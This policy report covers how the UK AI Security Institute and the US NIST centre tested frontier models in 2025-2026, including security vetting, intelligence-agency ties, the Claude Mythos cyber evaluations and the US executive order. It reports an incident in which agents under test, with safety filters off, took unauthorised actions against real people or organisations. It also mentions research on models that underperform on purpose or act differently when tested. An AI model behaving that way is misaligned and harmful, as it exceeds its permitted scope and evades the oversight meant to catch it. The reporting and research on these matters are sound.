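Under the plan staff described, NIST would review people from "high risk" countries by the end of March, "medium risk" countries by the end of September and close allies by the end of December. Laboratory leaders would also have to show that no qualified American was available. Ford's order sets a similar test for federal employees, but NIST would now have applied it to people it did not employ. Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) reports that NIST scientists understood the limits to cover even green-card holders.

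Most of these details come from anonymous staff, because NIST put almost nothing in writing, but they are fairly credible. Several researchers separately told Physics Today that a senior NIST manager had confirmed the policy at a meeting on 4 February, and NIST acknowledged in a statement that new criteria were coming. The agency had also shortened some people's agreements before it finished the policy.

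Burkhardt's email reversed only part of the change. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found in March that managers had stopped shortening agreements but had not restored the original dates of those they had already cut. The email also said that NIST was still reviewing its security procedures. Some foreign researchers decided to leave anyway. At a Senate hearing on 5 March, Arvind Raman, the nominee for NIST director, would not commit to letting current doctoral students finish their work there.

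The press reports concentrate on physics laboratories in Colorado and Maryland and do not mention the AI centre. A three-year limit would probably have done less harm at the centre, where testing a model before release takes weeks or months, than in quantum physics, where a doctorate may take five to seven years. Personal approval by the director would have been a bigger obstacle for a team that needed an outside expert quickly.

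The limits could also have affected the centre's work with companies. In their letter to Burkhardt, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) warned that the policy would severely restrict how industrial researchers could partner with NIST, especially in emerging fields that rely heavily on foreign talent. AI is one of those fields, and the centre depends on companies volunteering to help test their models. A company whose best expert on a new model was Chinese or Indian might have had to send someone else.

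## September 2025 to late 2026: the UK institute and the intelligence agencies

In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director of the AI Security Institute. He replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had moved to a more senior AI post at DSIT. The institute confirmed the appointment in October, after a news site asked about it (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ after about eleven months.

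Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called Beaumont's appointment a step towards security and defence and "away from safety". Transformer expected closer partnerships with the intelligence agencies. But ministers had made security the institute's stated purpose seven months earlier. Beaumont had also led an AI research laboratory, as well as managing the response to major terrorist incidents, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*.

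He also took over an international workforce, which GCHQ could not have hired because it employs only UK nationals. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) praised a team of experts "drawn from around the world".

### Who ran the research

The institute does not seem to have published who decided what under Beaumont, but official biographies give a fair idea. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who had headed safety at the original taskforce in 2023, was deputy director of the research unit. He set the research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams, according to his government web page, *Nate Burnikell*. Geoffrey Irving, the former Google DeepMind researcher, advised the team that studies whether models can hide their reasoning. Beaumont, a security official, therefore ran the organisation, while people who had been there since its first year or so directed the science.

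Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025 and split her time between the two jobs, the government said in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). This gave the institute's researchers a colleague in Downing Street. According to the Cabinet Office, she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, before becoming the institute's vice-chair, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

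In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT and moved its work with the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute's leadership changed again in August, when Henry de Zoete became director and Burnikell became chief strategy officer, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. De Zoete had helped to set up the institute as a government adviser and had founded a technology company. Earlier he was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the European Union, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). Neither man came from an intelligence agency, so GCHQ lost its direct link to the institute's leadership.

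### Work with the NCSC, the defence laboratory and the Home Office

The institute's partnership with the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, has the clearest public record. In October 2026 the government announced that the two bodies were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The partnership combines the institute's knowledge of how agents behave in tests with the NCSC's knowledge of how attacks on British organisations unfold.

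The government seems to have said little about the institute's partnerships with the Home Office and the defence laboratory Dstl since it announced them in February 2025. Neither partner appears to have published a joint evaluation with the institute or said how many people take part. The work may be secret, or there may be little of it.

### One evaluation: Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 the institute's cyber team tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave the team access before release, though no British law could have required it to.

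The team began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Each model had five attempts, with a budget of up to 50 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

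These challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. The team had therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that it completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the result probably understates what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

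The team later tested a newer version, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to finish both of the institute's simulations. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, results had by then departed so sharply from earlier trends that forecasting had become unreliable. The simulations were also of little use for measuring later models now that a model could finish both.

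#### What each audience received

Ministers used the findings within weeks. On 15 April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders that AI models were becoming capable of work that once required rare expertise (*AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026)). They cited the institute's tests of Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published his own letter in the *Financial Times* urging organisations to raise their basic security (*Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, techUK (2026)).

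Ofcom, the communications regulator, also cited the evaluation when it wrote to operators of essential services about a week after the ministers' letter. It described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model the institute had assessed before. The ministers' letter, as Digital Watch summarised it, had called the model "substantially" more capable. Readers could check both descriptions against the institute's published scores, which showed a rise from 16 steps to 22 and a first complete takeover.

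Anthropic presumably received more detail than anyone else outside government, but neither side seems to have published what the institute told the company about this version. Safety reports on later models give some idea of what the institute shares with companies. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable, two models released in summer 2026, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. Neither lists any from the American centre.

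The institute published the success rates, the number of attempts, the token budgets and the name of the model, and described the simulated network in a separate paper. Its first published results had not named the models, so by this measure it had become more open after putting "security" in its name, and under a director from GCHQ.

### What the institute publishes and what it withholds

Cyber research is perhaps the AI Security Institute's most public security work. In 2026 the institute compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, whose weights companies keep private. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use the gap to estimate how soon criminals will have a given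 ability without any company's safeguards to restrict them.

The institute has also disclosed a failure of its own, although officials could easily have cited security as a reason for saying less. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The agents under test had access to the open internet, and the team had switched off some of the agents' safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and a week later the institute released a full technical report alongside its *Incident Report*.

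Alignment research, which concerns whether models do what their developers intend, is similarly open. The model transparency team has published work on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests, and on open models that behave differently when they recognise a test. UK AISI says the team offers recruits the chance to publish and to work with outside groups. Much of this research uses models that anyone can download, which avoids both state and commercial secrets. But when the team reviews a company's safety case before a release, outsiders usually have to rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

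The institute publishes much less detail about chemistry and biology than about hacking. The microbiology scores it released in early 2024 showed a trend without helping anyone make a weapon. Later that year it published its cyber results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not its biology findings. There is a detailed public account of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, but there seems to be none of its abilities in biology.

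The institute's stated reasons in 2024 were general: to stop developers manipulating its tests, and to protect commercial and national-security information. Developers could manipulate cyber tests as easily as biology tests, so the first reason can't explain why the institute treats them differently. National security probably can, since the chemistry and biology team is the one whose researchers have generally needed Developed Vetting. But the institute does not seem to have explained publicly how it decides that a biological result is too sensitive, or who decides. Outside scientists therefore cannot tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous, embarrassing or uninteresting.

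### Budgets and staff

In July 2026 Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding of the American centre and more than three times the staff. The centre had about $15 million for the year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that it was spending over two years.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding, mid-2026 | Just under $90 million, calculated from Transformer's ratio | About $15 million |
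| New money | £120 million, announced in October 2026 | A proposed rise to $20 million, in a bill before Congress in July |
| Staff | "Hundreds"; more than three times the US total | No official total found |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the newest official figure, an extra £120 million for the institute. That is $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or more than ten times the American centre's annual funding. The Treasury did not say there how many years the money covers. If it covers three and the existing budget continues, the institute would have more than nine times as much a year as the American centre had in July.

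Staff numbers are vaguer. The institute grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in about two years, according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement that one of the institute's strategists would be its new head. Transformer's two ratios together imply that the British institute has nearly twice as much money per employee. Part of the extra money goes to people outside the institute, which says it has committed more than £15 million in research grants. Computing power and higher salaries may account for some of the rest.

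The Treasury also announced £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give it up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The lab may offer biologists another way into this work, though its clearance rules are not yet known.

### Whether close ties brought access and influence

The institute has influence in Whitehall. In late November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems. Burnham asked them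 to publish the letter, told a parliamentary committee the same day that humans must keep control of AI, and promised to put the subject at the top of Britain's G20 presidency. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

It is less clear how much of this influence comes from the intelligence agencies. Beaumont had left three months before the letter. Leung's post in Downing Street, the institute's money and its technical record explain the influence at least as well. The link with the NCSC probably mattered more for the Mythos findings, because businesses are used to acting on the NCSC's warnings.

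Access to models is an even weaker argument for the ties. AI companies were already letting the institute test unreleased models in 2024, before it changed its name and before Beaumont arrived. In September 2025 Britain and the United States promised to deepen the partnership between their institutes, including by exchanging staff. A year later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model.

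The request applied to everyone at the institute, whether they had Developed Vetting or only a basic check. Britain's long intelligence alliance with the United States did not prevent it. The White House reversed the request in October, according to a newspaper report that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British government said that tests of the latest models were under way. The interruption had lasted 17 days. British officials may have used security channels to end it, but there is no public evidence that they did.

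Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that does not depend on American companies, such as helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to verify claims about AI systems. They also think it could be an "honest broker" between countries, because neither AI superpower created it. A close association with GCHQ would make that role harder, at least with governments that GCHQ spies on.

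### Whether the ties weaken independence

The case that they do rests mainly on the institute's structure. GCHQ breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting British ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a new hacking technique stay secret. A GCHQ official headed the institute for eleven months before returning to the agency, and might have had reason not to displease it. The institute also sits inside the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and no law guarantees its right to publish. Burnham wanted the November letter made public, but a prime minister who disliked its contents could presumably have kept it private.

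The institute's conduct under Beaumont is fairly good evidence that a director's intelligence background need not make an institute less open. While he was director, it published detailed scores for the most capable hacking model it had tested and disclosed its own security incident within a week. Its researchers also kept publishing about deceptive models, a subject far from the usual concerns of an intelligence agency. Political control was a greater threat to openness at the American centre than Beaumont's background was at the UK institute. In the same summer, the Trump administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, although it was part of a civilian department and had no director from an intelligence agency.

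This evidence is strongest for cyber and alignment research, where outsiders can read the results. Outsiders can infer little from it about chemistry and biology. If GCHQ or Dstl had asked the institute to hold back a biological finding for a poor reason, the public record would probably look the same. An independent reviewer with the necessary clearance could check such decisions without publishing the findings, but the government does not seem to have appointed one.

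## April to August 2026: US security agencies take over part of model testing

Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking scores the British institute published in spring 2026, led officials in Washington to argue over which agency should test its successors. The centre at NIST, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been testing models since 2024. By the end of August, President Trump had given the NSA the power to decide which models needed special handling, officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and the centre had gone through two directors.

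Reporters learned much of this from anonymous sources. The table separates that material from on-the-record information.

| Date in 2026 | Event | On the record | Known only from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the director's job | The department's choice of Chris Fall instead | The White House's part in it; Burns's past at Anthropic as the reason |
| May | The centre announces testing agreements, and the announcement disappears | Both facts | The White House's displeasure |
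| May | Officials dispute who should test models | Comments from a member of Congress | The plan for a testing centre among the intelligence agencies |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The full text | Who won and lost in the drafting |
| By 9 June | The centre stops publishing assessments | A senator's letter of protest | The instruction and the reason for it |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models | The company's statement; testimony to Congress | Most of the internal debate |
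| 4 August | Officials show companies the testing framework | The June order to write one | Its completion, its contents and the decision not to publish it |
| 27 August | The NSA seeks access to all models | Its deputy director's public remarks | How it already uses Anthropic's models |

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the centre. He was gone after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the department's account, in which Burns was still going through the entry formalities when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for being willing to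 serve and said the department had changed its plans.

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Transformer also reports that the White House made the decision, and attributes it partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the company had refused to drop contract limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* of 19 April 2026 reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview anyway.

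If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of a former employer. None of these accounts mentions his clearance or nationality. Candidates can judge their chances by reading the vetting guidelines, but Burns could not have foreseen this from them. The centre also needs people who have worked on the most advanced models, which only a few companies build.

### The May testing agreements

On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* covers secrecy in one clause: the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that classified testing would happen, but NIST's wording only allows for it.

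Even so, the clause was a change from a year earlier, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations. Its agreements with companies now covered classified ones too. The centre was also recruiting for classified work, and published two job notices in 2026 that accepted only people who already had Top Secret clearance and SCI access.

The announcement contained some other details of how the testing worked:

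- Developers often gave the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do.
- Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS taskforce.
- The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not released.

A spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had new terms as well. Neither the centre nor the companies seem to have published any of the agreements, so it is unclear who decides that a test should be classified, or whether the developer then learns the result.

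The announcement disappeared within a week. On 11 May Reuters found that the page showed an error message, and later that it redirected to the centre's own site (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) dates the removal to 8 May and reports that the Post's sources blamed "sensitivity" at the White House. In July, two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models.

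### The dispute over who should test models

The Office of the National Cyber Director is a small White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. Its head, Sean Cairncross, wanted the intelligence agencies to have a larger part in testing. In May his office proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, house a new centre for evaluating AI models. Commerce officials resisted. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a Post article by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the argument a "knife fight". The proposal was not public, and the report of it relied on two anonymous people.

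Commerce argued that it already had a working evaluation system and had hired AI experts with advanced degrees, according to a summary on the site MEXC of the Post's story. Intelligence agencies have AI specialists too, and they know far more about real cyberattacks. Uren concluded that the government should draw on that expertise but should not make the intelligence agencies responsible for all of the testing, since the NSA has no special knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on intelligence matters in the House of Representatives, also said the Commerce Department should keep a role, Defense One (2026) reported.

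Trump postponed the executive order that was meant to settle the matter. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, reportedly objected, and dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center. The final order gave the most important decision to the NSA rather than creating a centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

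### What section 3 of the June order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The testing scheme is in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and works as follows:

1. The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They had 60 days, until 1 August.
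2. They work out how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
5. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
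6. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

The phrase "such a determination" in the third step is slightly ambiguous. It follows a clause about the threshold, so it could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government jobs, takes it to mean that the director decides whether each model is covered, and most commentators agree.

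Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. Government testers could have it from about 1 September. If they had not finished by 1 October, the order would not stop the company from releasing the model to the banks and power companies. Trump also ruled out using this section of the order to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

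Companies still have reasons to cooperate with the government because it can hurt them in other ways, as the Commerce Department showed ten days later when it acted against Anthropic.

#### What NIST lost

Under President Biden's 2024 memorandum, the NSA was already responsible for classified cyber tests, while NIST's institute ran the unclassified ones and was developers' main contact. Trump gave the NSA director a new power over individual models and reduced NIST to a body that the other agencies consult, through the Commerce Secretary, on the benchmark and the voluntary framework, though he did not tell the centre to stop testing. The NSA director does not have to consult NIST before making the determination.

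The two sides may have worked together more than this suggests. According to reports cited by Horizon, the NSA's AI Security Center was cooperating with CAISI on evaluations. But CAISI was only consulted, so its advice could be ignored, and its uncleared staff could not examine the benchmark it was advising on.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen would not count as a covered frontier model. The order made no new arrangements for biological or chemical risks, so the centre's own tests for those risks mattered as much as before.

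#### Who would do the work

The lead agencies were unevenly prepared. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers. CISA had lost about a third of its staff and was on its third acting director, and the Treasury had done little on AI before Mythos. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money and left unclear who would carry out technical tasks such as building the benchmark.

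Three days later Trump signed a companion directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. In it he told the NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies on securing their models. According to Horizon, this could include joint exercises in attacking the models and help with vetting companies' staff. He also ordered the government's personnel agency to create a reserve of outside AI experts, vetted in advance, whom agencies could call on. This could spare agencies the usual wait for vetting after a job offer. The memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, however, so it is uncertain how much the department's centre would benefit.

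About six Anthropic engineers were apparently already on site at the NSA to help the agency use Mythos, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of a *Financial Times* report (2026) based on anonymous sources.

### The halt to publication

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. The stated reason was that the government was implementing the executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* also linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

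The *Journal* named Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction, but its sources were anonymous and the White House does not seem to have published any order. When asked about the story, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Several weeks later, Transformer treated the halt as fact, and there seems to be no official denial.

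Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the reports with a letter of protest to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. His main arguments were that public findings help other researchers build better tests, that AI companies trust the centre's experts, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in its models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

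Budd called the NSA's expertise critical, acknowledged that foreign governments might steal American technology, and wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. He asked that the White House, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

#### The case for secrecy

The best reason for a classified benchmark is that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026), a critic of the benchmark, accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Secrecy also makes the test harder for developers to manipulate, which is one of the British institute's reasons for keeping its own methods confidential.

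Some test results are dangerous to publish. According to Defense One (2026), Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner's account is second-hand and gives few details, but no government would want to publish the full report of such a test before repairing the systems.

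These arguments justify hiding the test questions and the particular weaknesses that a model found, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding its overall scores. The British institute had published Mythos Preview's success rates two months earlier while keeping many of its tests private. Secrecy makes even less sense for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the centre had assessed publicly on 1 May. Anyone, including a foreign government, can download that model and test it.

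#### Objections to the classified scheme

Hickok's main objection is that outsiders cannot check the NSA's decisions. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives Congress's audit office no role, and gives outsiders no way to see whether the agency applies its threshold consistently. She contrasts this with drug approvals and car safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and courts can later review the records. The comparison is imperfect because the makers of those products must seek approval, while AI developers take part voluntarily. But a company that wants to know why its model crossed the threshold would have a similar interest in seeing the criteria.

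Hickok also warns that developers without a security clearance may not learn how their own models scored. But the order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials could write up the findings at a lower classification, as the Energy Department did for Anthropic with its list of nuclear warning signs. Otherwise, a company would need cleared staff to receive the results, and they could not tell its foreign engineers what to fix.

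The Brennan Center warned that government testers and a developer may disagree about how serious a flaw is or how to fix it, and that 30 days is a short time to settle this. Some companies also preferred a civilian tester. According to Horizon, OpenAI argued publicly that a civilian agency should do the evaluations and that the centre should have a more central role.

### The export controls on Anthropic

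On 12 June Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version for the general public with more safeguards, and Anthropic had released it that week. In his letter he wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy.

The order did require the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. American export law allows this because it treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic said the ban applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according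 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The two descriptions may cover slightly different groups, because "foreign person" in export law normally excludes permanent residents, while "foreign national" in ordinary speech includes them. Rafael, the hypothetical Brazilian with a green card, might have lost his access if the rule said "foreign national" but kept it if the rule said "foreign person".

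Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, probably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, although the agency's staff are American citizens with some of the highest clearances in the government.

#### Whether foreign institutes lost access

The order covered exports to every country, so it applied to the British institute. Published descriptions mention no exemption for allied governments. The institute's researchers had evidently examined Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before the ban, since Anthropic's safety report on the models lists vulnerabilities that the institute found.

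The institute had access to the models by July. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions during that month's cyber evaluations that the institute later disclosed. The institute had probably lost access for some or all of the time the order was in force, but neither it nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed this. Late in June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release the models to selected trusted partners, which may have included the institute.

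The restrictions ended after 18 days. Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that it no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The interruption showed that an allied institute's access to an American model could depend on a letter from the Commerce Department, whatever clearances the institute's staff held.

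#### How officials reached the decision

The classified process that Trump had ordered ten days earlier did not yet exist, so it played no part. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the government had not held an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The concern seems to have come from Amazon, which, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, raised safety issues about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

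The centre belongs to the department that issued the order but seems to have had little influence on the decision. It apparently tested the model a few days before Anthropic withdrew it, and its director, Fall, was briefed on what the model could do. Transformer judged that those evaluations hardly affected the outcome. Fall then held technical meetings with the company while more senior officials negotiated over its future.

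Members of Congress questioned the department's use of its powers. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) called the action a significant new application of export controls to AI, with consequences well beyond one company.

Fall resigned in July, less than three months after he started. A Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that Arvind Raman, by then the director of NIST, had taken over as acting head of the centre. Neither Mitchell nor the department gave a reason for Fall's departure.

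### The unpublished August framework

A White House official told reporters on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them the government would not publish it.

Trump had classified the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. The official acknowledged this to Axios, and said of unclassified material that "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026).

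What outsiders know of the contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August 2026 quoted without names:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
- During the 30 days before release, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.
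- "Employees" have limited access to the model in that period.
- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, not a single agency.

The rule on employees could greatly affect researchers. Nolan thinks it applies to the developer's own staff, who often use a new model at work long before its public release. If so, a company that volunteered a model might have to keep most of its engineers away from it for a month. The anonymous accounts do not show whether the limits depend on clearance or citizenship. A rule that admitted only cleared Americans would be very awkward for AI companies, which employ many foreigners.

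It is also unknown whether allied governments count as trusted partners. Britain did not respond when asked, and the European Union declined to comment, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

#### Open models and smaller companies

The framework reportedly excludes open models and explicitly states that it does not restrict them after release. This fits the administration's wider policy. Cairncross said in August that the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion also has a practical reason, since controlled early access has little effect once anyone can download a model.

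But the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. The centre had published assessments of these models until June. While its reports were halted, American businesses had no new public assessments of the models from the centre, and the framework did not cover them either.

Smaller companies not invited to the briefing complained that they could not tell whether their models would be covered, and some feared that customers would prefer products the government had reviewed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public, and said such a rulebook cannot work if only technology companies can read it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

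Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, told reporters that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But civilian control would not guarantee that openness, since the centre was already in a civilian department when officials stopped its reports.

### The NSA's wish for access to all models

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency was talking extensively with industry, especially the companies that build the most advanced systems. Because Kosiba spoke on the record, his remarks are better evidence of the agency's intentions than most of the summer's reporting.

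Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not name any company or confirm that one had submitted an unreleased model under the new framework. His reference to "all" models also went further than the framework, which reportedly covers only the most capable closed models.

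The NSA wants the models for its own operations as well as for testing. Officials told the *New York Times* that it was trying out versions of Mythos on the defences of American military networks, and measuring how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience should make the agency a better judge of what a hacking model can do. Using the models in operations also gives it an interest in who else gets them and when, since a flaw in widely used software is less useful to a spy agency once a bank or a power company has found and fixed it. Kosiba promised that people would always check the agency's use of AI against surveillance law, but that internal check would not test whether the NSA had classified a model correctly.

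## September to December 2026: the renamed US centre and the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". By the next day NIST's careers page listed its AI centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the centre's third name in under three years.

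### A new name for the same duties

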